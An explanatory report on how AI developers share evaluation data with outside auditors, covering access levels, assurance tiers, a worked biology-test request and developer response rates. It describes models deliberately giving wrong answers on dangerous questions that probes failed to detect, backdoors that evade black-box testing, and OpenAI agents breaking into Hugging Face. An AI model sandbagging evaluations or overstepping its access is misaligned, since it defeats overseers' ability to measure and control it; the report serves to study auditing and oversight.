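# How reliably AI developers share evaluation data with outside auditors when sharing is voluntary

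## What auditors ask for and what makes sharing voluntary

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities and publish summaries of the results. Outsiders need the underlying material to check a summary, and usually only the developer has it. Few laws require developers to share it, so regulators, government testing institutes and independent reviewers have mostly worked with whatever developers agreed to give them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that developers took part by choice, that only a few did, and that evaluators depended on company goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

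### From the headline score to the release decision

A request usually starts from a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Suppose an auditor reads in one that a new model passed a dangerous-capability test because it scored below the level, on a set of biology problems, at which the developer would consider it a real help to someone making a weapon. The auditor asks the developer for the evidence.

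OpenAI's 2025 biology results for its o3 model would give anyone reason to write to the company for more information. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which put them just short of its threshold for high risk. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI thought the test was nearing saturation, the point where models score too high for it to tell them apart. On the others, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes OpenAI for never explaining how it got from these scores to its conclusion, or what result would have changed that conclusion. The same scores could also suggest that o3 was already over the threshold.

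The headline score is the only evidence the auditor already has. The auditor also needs to know the method behind it, meaning which version of the model was tested, whether its safeguards were on, what tools it had and how many tries it got. The number of tries alone can raise a score above the threshold. If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each problem on each try, and the tries are independent, it scores about 20 percent with one try per problem, which is below a threshold of 50 percent. With ten tries, its chance of solving a given problem at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Both scores are accurate, but the number of tries matters because a person with bad intentions can try as often as they like.

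Published reports tend only to outline the method. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) graded 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they covered each kind of context. Coverage of test procedures averaged 1.15, while coverage of the access and resources that testers had, such as compute, time and whether safeguards were on, averaged 0.35.

Auditors also ask for the exact prompts and the rules that a person or another model used to grade the answers. They need these to judge whether the test measures the danger at all. If a grader fails workable answers over trivial omissions, for example, the model will look safer than it is.

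Transcripts are the full record of what the model wrote and did. An auditor reads them to find out why the model failed, because a low score can mean that it lacked the knowledge, that it refused, or that a tool crashed halfway. Refusals matter most because they lower the score without showing what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards. Developers sometimes share this level of detail. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access to their most capable internal models. That access included the raw chains of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers.

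Discarded runs are the ones the developer left out of the published figure, for a good reason (a server went down) or a bad one. If a model would cross the threshold in 70 percent of runs, a developer who makes five runs and publishes only the lowest result has an 83 percent chance of publishing one below the threshold. Auditors can't detect this from the transcript of the published run. The raw results consist of the prompts, outputs, grading, transcripts and discarded runs.

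The last layer concerns the company more than the model. It consists of the memos, minutes and messages that record who saw the result, how they interpreted it and whether it affected the decision to release. Even a sound test does little good if the people deciding on release see its result only after they have decided. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have governance records and staff interviews as well as technical access, because they argue that risk comes from how an organisation runs its systems as well as from the model itself.

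### Who asks, and what for

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. The word "audit" is used more loosely. Staufer and colleagues use it for the formal process built around an evaluation, while *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) uses it for tests that an outsider runs directly on a model. When an outsider requests data, it is more useful to know how they plan to use it than whether they call their work an audit.

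An external evaluator runs its own tests, so it needs working access to the model and enough information about the developer's method to know whether the two sets of results are comparable. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, all of which can weaken the tests. Evaluators also have material to keep private, such as held-out test sets, which Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note lose their value once a developer has seen the questions. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are included here as external evaluators because, although they are government bodies, they test models by agreement.

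An external auditor checks a developer's safety claims or practices against evidence or a standard. New tests show what a model does now, but the auditor also needs the developer's own records to check whether it reported earlier findings honestly. The standard is often the developer's safety framework, its published policy on how it will test for and manage severe risks. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and the first pilot followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. If a framework promises stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, the auditor needs the raw results to tell whether the model has crossed it. The same organisation can both test models and audit developers. METR runs tests, and in 2025 it also reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The evidence in that report ranged from capability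 scores to the observed behaviour of models already in use.

A regulator is a public authority that decides whether a developer has complied with a rule and can act if it has not. It needs records that will hold up if the developer's lawyers challenge them. Some regulators have an information-request power, the legal authority to demand documents or data, with a penalty for not supplying them.

Auditors need more from developers after an accident. In August 2026, METR and others investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough inquiry requires the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or environments to reconstruct events, and interviews with staff.

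### Four footings for voluntary sharing

Sharing is voluntary when no law compels it. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says voluntary exchanges with government can be informal and ongoing, shaped by what both sides agree is useful, and distinguishes them from formal incident reporting. Even so, a developer may have partly committed itself to sharing before an auditor asks.

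A request alone does not oblige a developer to share data. If the developer doesn't answer, the auditor's only recourse is to publish what happened.

A developer that makes a public pledge has at least said in advance that it will share. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised public transparency about how they assess and manage risk. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) quotes an exception that lets them withhold information if sharing it would increase risk or divulge commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each company judges for itself what is disproportionate, though it should still share the more detailed material with "trusted actors", including its home government. Newer pledges go further. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario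 Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Journalists, customers and rival companies can embarrass a developer that breaks such a pledge, but an auditor cannot force it to comply.

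A private contract is enforceable, but only by its signatories and only on its written terms. Brundage and colleagues describe the usual contracts as bespoke and confidential, so the public rarely learns the terms. A contract may bind the evaluator more tightly than the developer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto its publication and redact any part, though Anthropic redacted nothing. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues more harshly that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. An evaluator could in principle sue over a broken contract, but it would probably not get another contract afterward.

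A signed code of practice comes closest to law. The main example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing is optional and is one way for developers to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which applies whether or not they sign. The European Commission enforces the Act, and outside evaluators gain no enforcement rights. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, so a developer could argue that narrow access was enough.

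### Why developers refuse and why they agree

Trade secrecy is the objection that applies to the most levels of access. Even an ordinary query interface leaks information. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which outsiders used one to infer a model's characteristics, extract its training data or train a competing model on its answers. Deeper access exposes more, and *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* states flatly that providers will not open a model's internal computations for this reason. Sources told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that developers fear evaluators working on their premises could carry proprietary knowledge to a rival. Another source said that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reviewer needs to judge the risk.

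Anthropic has made a version of the argument that is partly about safety. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Security is a separate worry, because attackers could use a detailed account of how a model might help with a weapon or how its safeguards work. A developer can redact a single document for both commercial and security reasons. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it counted five redactions, four labelled as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR noted that one of the four contained only commercially sensitive material, not intellectual property.

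Sharing transcripts raises privacy concerns when they record real customers' conversations. The legal risk is greatest for internal records, because a plaintiff's lawyer would want any memo in which staff voice doubts about a release. Goyal and colleagues mention a wave of lawsuits over harms linked to chatbots. Anthropic's October 2026 terms with METR reflect both concerns. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic may redact customer data, material under attorney-client privilege and details of model architecture, among other things.

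Sharing data also takes staff time. Someone, usually a safety employee, has to find the transcripts, remove personal data and answer follow-up questions. *Attaching requirements to model releases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that if each release comes with more requirements, companies will press these employees to complete them quickly and badly.

Developers also have reasons to agree, and the most obvious is credibility. A developer gains little trust by evaluating itself favorably, and Brundage and colleagues expect an outside audit to help it win over cautious business customers, government buyers and insurers. They add that audit findings may serve as evidence in court, so legal exposure can encourage or discourage sharing. Good publicity is another reason to agree. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the report on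 the Hugging Face break-in, complained that OpenAI got the public relations benefit of an independent inquiry without the scrutiny.

Outside expertise is itself useful to developers. According to Brundage and colleagues, before release British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then fixed.

Developers may also hope that sharing will ward off regulation. Brundage and colleagues observe that early norms about access and disclosure can shape what later, more formal oversight can realistically demand, so companies have a reason to help set those norms while sharing is still voluntary. SE Gyges writes that Anthropic's offer to METR looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

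Companies differ widely in how much they share. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that IBM is the only company in its index that opens its training data to outsiders such as auditors, while xAI and Midjourney share no information about theirs.

### What can come back

The auditor who asked for the biology evidence may get all of it. Short of that, there are five outcomes to keep apart.

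| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Non-response | The auditor writes twice and nobody replies. |
| Refusal | The developer replies that it does not release transcripts. |
| Partial response | The developer sends the prompts and grading rules and declines to send the transcripts. |
| Delay | The developer sends everything three weeks after it has released the model. |
| Selective sharing | The developer sends transcripts of the runs that stayed below the threshold and keeps back those that crossed it. |

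A refusal is more useful to an auditor than silence, because it usually comes with a reason the auditor can test or work around. If a request has no deadline, it is hard to tell a delay from a non-response until the answer arrives. Delay can also defeat the purpose of the request. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records a case in which outside testers finished only after the developer had deployed the model widely inside the company.

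When a developer gives a partial response, the auditor can see what is missing. In the Hugging Face investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues, OpenAI gave three researchers six days in its offices to work on seven agreed questions, but they could not query the main model involved. Selective sharing leaves out material in ways that favour the developer, and it is harder to spot because the auditor may not know the missing material exists.

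In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the same document for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that the company added that it might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied 1.97. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement matched the company's best guess. But the public report left out how close the estimate was to two, which METR could see only because it had the private version.

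## Choosing what to request

An auditor should start from the exact claim and work out what evidence would show it to be false. METR could have learned very little about Anthropic's "factor of 2" statement by querying the Claude models, because the statement concerned the pace of the company's research. For other claims, the model itself is the best evidence. If a developer says its chatbot refuses to write malware, an auditor can check by asking it to write some.

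Knowing which way a claim might be wrong also helps an auditor decide what to request. When a developer reports a low score on a dangerous-capability test, the concern is that the model can do more than the score suggests. Test questions leaked into the training data would have raised the score, so the auditor doesn't need the training data to address that concern. When the developer reports a high score on an honesty test, the same kind of leak would make the model look more honest than it is, so the request should include the training data.

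A narrow request takes less of the developer's staff time and gives its lawyers less to object to, but it also shows the auditor less of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of one model can still mislead, because the developer may run a riskier version, perhaps internally or with looser safeguards for one customer.

### Levels of access

With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, but some forms of this access are better than others. Charnock and colleagues include the raw chain of thought, the ability to switch off the filters around the model, and "helpful-only" versions of the model, which were never trained to refuse. Testing a helpful-only version keeps refusals from lowering the score.

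Black-box access is enough to show that a model can do something, such as carry out a cyberattack, because one success proves it, but it gives much weaker evidence that a model can't. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that no finite set of queries covers all possible inputs, and that ordinary test sets miss jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on a behaviour).

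Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals. The most limited form adds log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word. If an auditor asks a model the same multiple-choice question 100 times, the estimated rate of correct answers can still be off by about ten percentage points in either direction. If the model answers without reasoning first, log-probabilities give that rate from a single query. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning as grey-box access, meaning that the auditor may train the model further on data the auditor chooses. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, so it gives a better idea of the worst case.

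White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it works) and its gradients, which show how a small change in any of those numbers would alter the output. An auditor can use gradients to search methodically for inputs that make the model misbehave, and can sometimes find evidence in the activations that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect answers and compare them, while white-box access lets the auditor test whether the activations distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they don't, the model is unlikely to pander to either group. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box methods on a closed model.

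None of this shows how the developer ran its own tests. To learn that, an auditor needs "outside-the-box" access, which is Casper and colleagues' term for access to documents, code, training data and internal results.

People in the field use these labels loosely. Casper and colleagues put fine-tuning under white-box access, and Brundage and colleagues list logits, the raw scores behind log-probabilities, in a package they call black-box. A developer could agree to "grey-box access" and deliver something the auditor has no use for, so a request should name each item the auditor needs.

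A request should also state how many days of access the auditor needs. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators who get one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they don't have time to build new tests or rerun failed ones. External evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The argument over deeper access

Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024, when all the external audits they knew of on leading models had been black-box. They feared that this practice would become the norm. They also thought a weak audit could do more harm than no audit by giving the public a false reason to trust a system.

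Cen and Alur (2024) take a less strict view in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but say it carries fewer risks than deeper access and its results show how the system would behave in use. They leave open when an auditor needs more access.

Developers mostly object that deeper access could leak trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept that it also creates a security risk, since an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its filters will learn things useful to an attacker. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. They also suspect that developers resist access because close scrutiny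 could expose poor performance or careless risk management and leave them open to lawsuits.

They respond to the leak problem by saying that developers can allow most white-box methods without handing over the model. The auditor's code can run on the developer's servers, or the auditor can work on the premises under a non-disclosure agreement. They argue that developers already accept a similar risk from their own employees, whom rivals regularly try to hire. But they admit that nobody has yet built an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure at once.

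The risk of leaks is a much better reason to withhold model weights than to withhold the records an auditor most often needs. A rival would learn very little from a list of test runs and their scores.

### Measuring what access is worth

This argument went on for years with few measurements of how much access an auditor needs. Goyal and colleagues published some in November 2026. They chose audit tasks with known answers and trained a small neural network, a "probe", to stand in for the auditor. They varied how much of the model's internals the probe received, how many queries it got, and how large it was, which they used as a measure of the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds and scored the probe on cases it had not trained on.

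In the first task, the probe had to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, which is the difference between two groups' rates of "yes". The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, each of which gave a yes or no to members of both groups. A classifier that accepts 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other has a gap of 0.15. In the range of 4 to 100 queries, more queries cut the probe's average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of the classifier's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

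The second task was to detect a developer who receives one query but returns the model's response to a different one, which the researchers simulated with 1,500 small classifiers. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With only the yes-or-no answer, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score behind the answer raised it by 0.08 on average. Adding the classifier's last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first by 0.05. This brought the AUROC to roughly 0.69, an average that includes auditors with only one query per model. With this extra access, more queries helped, up to about 100.

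The simulated developer in this task cheated carefully, choosing substitutes on which the model was about equally confident. When the researchers dropped that precaution, they could detect the cheating almost perfectly from the raw score alone. Limited access may therefore be enough to catch a careless developer.

The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Each model had said whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive, and the probe had to pick out the lies without seeing the instructions. Letting the probe read the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 when the probe had no hidden layers to read and about 0.06 when it did. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most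 0.035.

#### Trading one resource for another

Goyal and colleagues present these results as level curves, each joining the combinations of resources that give the same audit quality. On Mistral, a probe with 3,000 transcripts and log-probabilities averaged 0.883, and a probe with 180 transcripts and one hidden layer averaged 0.884. These combinations lie on practically the same curve, so if Mistral's developer refused to share the hidden layer, the auditor could instead request log-probabilities and about 17 times as many transcripts, with almost no loss in audit quality.

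On other models the trade can fail. The averages below are for the largest probes.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 |

On Qwen, an auditor with thirty times the data is still far behind. An auditor won't know in advance whether an unfamiliar model resembles Mistral or Qwen, which is a reason to be careful about giving up access for more data.

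Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that different kinds of access "do not appear to be substitutable". For instance, a backdoor may be very hard to find from a model's outputs, even with the full training data. Goyal and colleagues conclude that resources can be exchangeable, but no number of yes-or-no answers helped in their second task, which supports Charnock and colleagues' view. Extra data can replace access when the data contains some trace of what the auditor is looking for.

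Deeper access didn't make the lie detectors reliable on new kinds of lie, either. Probes given every layer and all the data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but 0.67 on others. In one of the new settings, a user with a stated harmful purpose asked questions about weapons or hacking, and the model withheld the correct answer by choosing a wrong one. This resembles the deception that most worries auditors of dangerous capabilities. There, the probes with full access scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. Without hidden layers, they had scored slightly higher, at 0.57 and 0.56.

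#### Limits of the experiments

The experiments simulated auditors and trained them on examples labeled with the right answers, which real auditors seldom have. A better method might achieve more with the same resources, so the scores are a lower bound on what those resources allow. Two of the three tasks used tiny networks with five inputs. The third used much larger language models but tested only one audit goal, with benchmark data.

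The experiments did not include documents, logs or training data among the resources, which is the biggest gap for someone drafting a request. Goyal and colleagues say their method could include them. No one has yet measured, for example, how many transcripts could substitute for the minutes of a release meeting, and no such trade-off has been measured for any test of dangerous capabilities. The experiments support asking for a substitute when a developer refuses something, but they don't show how much of the substitute to request.

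### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues start with how confident the public needs to be in an audit's conclusion, then work out what the auditor must receive. Each of their four AI Assurance Levels includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | What the auditor receives | What the audit can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited (weeks to a few months) | Black-box access to several versions, with chains of thought, logits and switchable filters; written statements from the company; some internal information about the one system | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents |
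| 2, moderate (months) | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; decision records; past incidents; interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked evaluation results; policies that staff don't follow |
| 3, high (several years) | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs |
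| 4, very high (continuous) | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

They recommend level 1 as the baseline for all frontier AI, mainly because it is achievable. It matches the best current practice, and early pilots have already taken place. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. But a level 1 auditor accepts most of what the company says without verifying it. Such an audit might find no sign, after three weeks of testing, that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but it would cover little else about the company.

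Level 2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, whose systems are the newest and least understood. They suggest that this group could include, for example, any company that in the past year has built a system within three months of the state of the art. At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can rerun a sample of the developer's own evaluations. They estimated that level 2 would cost $1 million or more, and expected it to be workable by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. They don't ask for levels 3 and 4 yet because neither was technically or organisationally feasible when they wrote.

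Cherry-picking is among the simplest ways to mislead an auditor, but auditors need at least level 2 access to detect it. An auditor with level 1 access can still request the one record that would expose it.

### A worked request

Suppose a developer reports that its new model solved 40 of 200 biology problems, or 20 percent, with its safeguards off and one try at each problem. This is below the developer's 50 percent threshold for concern, so the developer concludes that the model would give little help to someone making a weapon. The auditor wants to check that conclusion and ranks the items it could request as follows.

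| Rank | Item | Conclusion that falls if the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Record of the test set-up: model version, safeguards, tools, tries | The score describes the model that customers will get |
| Essential | List of every run, with its score and the reason for discarding any | 20 percent is a typical result and not the lowest of several |
| Essential | Prompts and grading rules | The problems test the danger, and the graders accepted workable answers |
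| Essential | Ten failed attempts, which the auditor picks at random | The model failed because it lacked the knowledge |
| Useful | Query access to the tested version, with safeguards off | Someone who tries ten times would still get little help |
| Useful | Permission to fine-tune the model | Further training would not bring out a hidden ability |
| Replaceable | Transcripts of all 160 failed attempts | None, if the auditor gets the random ten and they look clean |
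| Replaceable | Log-probabilities | None, if the auditor can repeat queries often enough |

Ten transcripts are enough because the auditor only needs to know whether the score could really belong above the threshold. To reach 50 percent, the model would need 60 more correct answers, so at least 60 of its 160 failures would have to be false ones, caused by a refusal, a crashed tool or an unfair grader. If that many were false, a random sample of ten would have less than a 1 percent chance of including none of them. If a few of the ten are refusals, the auditor has a specific reason to ask for more. The sample won't reveal a model that fails on purpose and hides it well, and judging by the lie-detection results, access to the model's internals might not either.

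Biology transcripts can contain hazardous details. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers redact what isn't central to the result, or show hazardous material only to evaluators with strong security. Redacting ten transcripts is also much easier than redacting 160.

The list omits minutes of the release meeting because they bear on a separate claim and belong in their own request. It also omits the model's weights, which would help an auditor look for backdoors, because this claim isn't about backdoors.

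If the developer refuses to share even the ten transcripts, the auditor can ask instead for a written yes-or-no answer to a precise question, such as whether refusals or tool failures account for more than a tenth of the failed attempts. Charnock and colleagues place such statements at the bottom of their scale for sharing internal results, below descriptions of method and well below full transcripts. METR has accepted a statement from OpenAI confirming that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An auditor who relies on such an answer should report it as the developer's statement, not as a finding.

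## How often developers answer, and what they leave out

Two groups have sent developers long questionnaires several times and published who replied. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. A developer gets one point for each of 100 items that it discloses adequately, from the sources of its training data to the results of its risk tests. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, surveys developers before grading their safety practices.

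The Foundation Model Transparency Index has no response rate for 2023 because its researchers scored ten developers from public documents and didn't ask them for reports, though developers could contest their scores. The researchers began asking for reports in 2024, and 14 of 19 developers agreed, according to Stanford CRFM (2024), the Stanford centre behind the index. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 developers and received 7 reports. Five of nine companies answered the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July.

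| Request | Developers asked | Developers that answered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency index, 2023 | None (10 scored from public documents) | – | – |
| Transparency index, 2024 | 19 | 14 | 74% |
| Transparency index, 2025 | 23 | 7 | 30% |
| Future of Life survey, July 2025 | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Future of Life survey, December 2025 | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| Future of Life survey, July 2026 | 9 | 5 | 56% |

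Both groups publish the answers, and the Future of Life Institute tells companies to leave confidential information out. The rates therefore measure how willing developers are to answer in public. Developers might share more with an auditor who offers confidentiality, and much less with one who asks for raw transcripts, which neither group requested in its questionnaire.

Developers can also voluntarily report on their risk management to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD summarised the first reports in September 2025. Any organisation that develops advanced AI may take part, and there is no fixed list of companies that should have reported, so the number of reports doesn't give a response rate.

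### The sixteen that sent no report

Only seven of the sixteen companies missing from the 2025 index are known to have declined: 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia. Zhipu AI and Stability AI never replied. Wan and colleagues say they contacted ten companies that they could not include, but they do not name the tenth or explain its absence.

The other six were Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The researchers thought these companies were too important to leave out, so they searched public documents and wrote the reports themselves. They don't record whether each of the six refused or didn't reply. Between 7 and 14 of the 23 could therefore have refused, and between 2 and 9 could have not replied.

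Some of the six engaged later. When the researchers sent all 13 companies their draft scores, Anthropic and DeepSeek commented, although neither had written a report. Anthropic's staff commented at length. In the terms used for individual requests, commenting without writing a report is closer to a partial response than to a refusal.

Three of the companies that declined gave reasons, which the researchers reported without naming the companies. One didn't consider itself an AI developer. Another thought this sort of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. The third said its team was too busy. That may well have been true, since companies had four weeks to report on 100 items, with up to two more weeks if they asked. It is also the easiest of the three reasons for an auditor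 to address, by allowing more time or sending a shorter list.

### Past answers as a guide to future ones

The table follows the nine companies in the July 2026 survey through both records. Z.ai is the current name of Zhipu AI.

| Developer | Transparency index, 2024 | Transparency index, 2025 | Future of Life survey, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Sent report | Sent report | Answered |
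| OpenAI | Sent report | Sent report | Answered |
| Meta | Sent report | Sent report | Began answering |
| Anthropic | Sent report | No report, but commented on its scores | Answered |
| Mistral | Sent report | No report | No answer |
| xAI | Not scored | No report | Stopped answering |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | No report, but commented on its scores | No answer |
| Alibaba | Not scored | No report | No answer |
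| Z.ai | Not scored | No reply | Answered |

It is hard to predict whether Meta or xAI will reply. In 2025 Meta sent the Stanford team a full report but didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's surveys, while xAI answered the surveys but sent Stanford nothing. In the 2026 survey, Meta answered and xAI did not. The total doesn't reflect these changes, because five developers answered in both December 2025 and July 2026. Z.ai also answered one questionnaire and ignored the other.

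A developer's reply evidently depends on who is asking and what they ask for, and a company that was helpful one year may not be the next. Past reporting is still some guide to future reporting, since all seven companies that reported to the index in 2025 had also reported in 2024. But only half of the 14 companies that reported in 2024 did so again, though the researchers may not have asked all of them.

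Someone auditing the most capable models will care more about the largest developers than about the full list of 23. The Frontier Model Forum had six members when Wan and colleagues wrote. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI sent reports, Microsoft declined, and Anthropic commented on its scores. Four of six is a much higher rate than 30 percent, but the group is very small.

### How much nine companies can establish

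Suppose the nine companies in the July 2026 survey were a random sample from a large population of developers, and someone wanted to know what share of that population would answer. Five of nine is 56 percent, but a quite different underlying rate could easily have produced five answers by luck. A 95 percent Wilson interval contains every underlying rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with the result, meaning that the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*:

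|5/9 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/9)

Solving this for *p* gives a range from about 27 to 81 percent, so nine companies are too few to show whether developers usually answer such surveys or usually ignore them. The same calculation gives 16 to 75 percent for July 2025 and 31 to 86 percent for December 2025. The three ranges overlap so much that they offer no evidence of a trend. With nine companies, one company's decision to answer or not changes the response rate by 11 points.

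The Future of Life Institute chose the nine companies deliberately rather than at random. It picked developers with highly capable models and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. It kept DeepSeek, which had no model in the top ten at the time, because of the company's continued investment. A confidence interval can't correct for this kind of selection. If the auditor cares only about these nine developers, the response rate for that survey is exactly five of nine and needs no interval, but it's still a poor basis for predicting the rate in the next survey.

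The index's response rate fell from 74 to 30 percent, which is too large a drop to be chance alone, but the researchers also asked a different set of companies, including Chinese developers for the first time. Following the same companies from one year to the next would be fairer. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), nine companies have scores for both years. All nine sent reports in 2024, and seven did in 2025. But the 2024 edition scored only companies that sent reports, so this group's response rate started at 100 percent and could not rise.

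### Why the average score fell

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then dropped to 40.69. The researchers changed their method each time, so the rise and fall may not reflect changes in how open developers were.

In 2024, companies could include previously unpublished information in their reports. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average developer did this for 16.6 of the 100 items, and that these disclosures account for much of the rise in scores.

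The drop in 2025 has several causes. The researchers kept only 9 items unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, and they deliberately made some items stricter. For example, a developer could once score a point for describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but now had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI also joined the index, and their scores average 21.5.

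The third cause is that the 2025 edition included companies that hadn't sent reports. The seven companies that sent reports averaged 54, and the six that didn't averaged 25. If the researchers had scored only companies that sent reports, as they did in 2024, they would have avoided most of the fall, and the average would have gone from 58 to 54.

Some developers did become less open, however. OpenAI disclosed in 2024 which company supplied its computing power, but didn't in 2025. AI21 Labs likewise stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published the kinds of behaviour it restricted in its Llama 2 model but nothing comparable for Llama 4, which had no technical report. Comparing one company's answers to the same question over time gives better evidence of declining openness than the average score does.

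IBM's score rose from 64 points to 95 and Writer's from 56 to 72, despite the stricter items. Meta's fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI's from 49 to 35. Both of those companies sent reports in both years, so the switch to reports written by the researchers can't explain their losses. It could explain part of Mistral's fall from 55 to 18.

### Does sending a report make a company more open?

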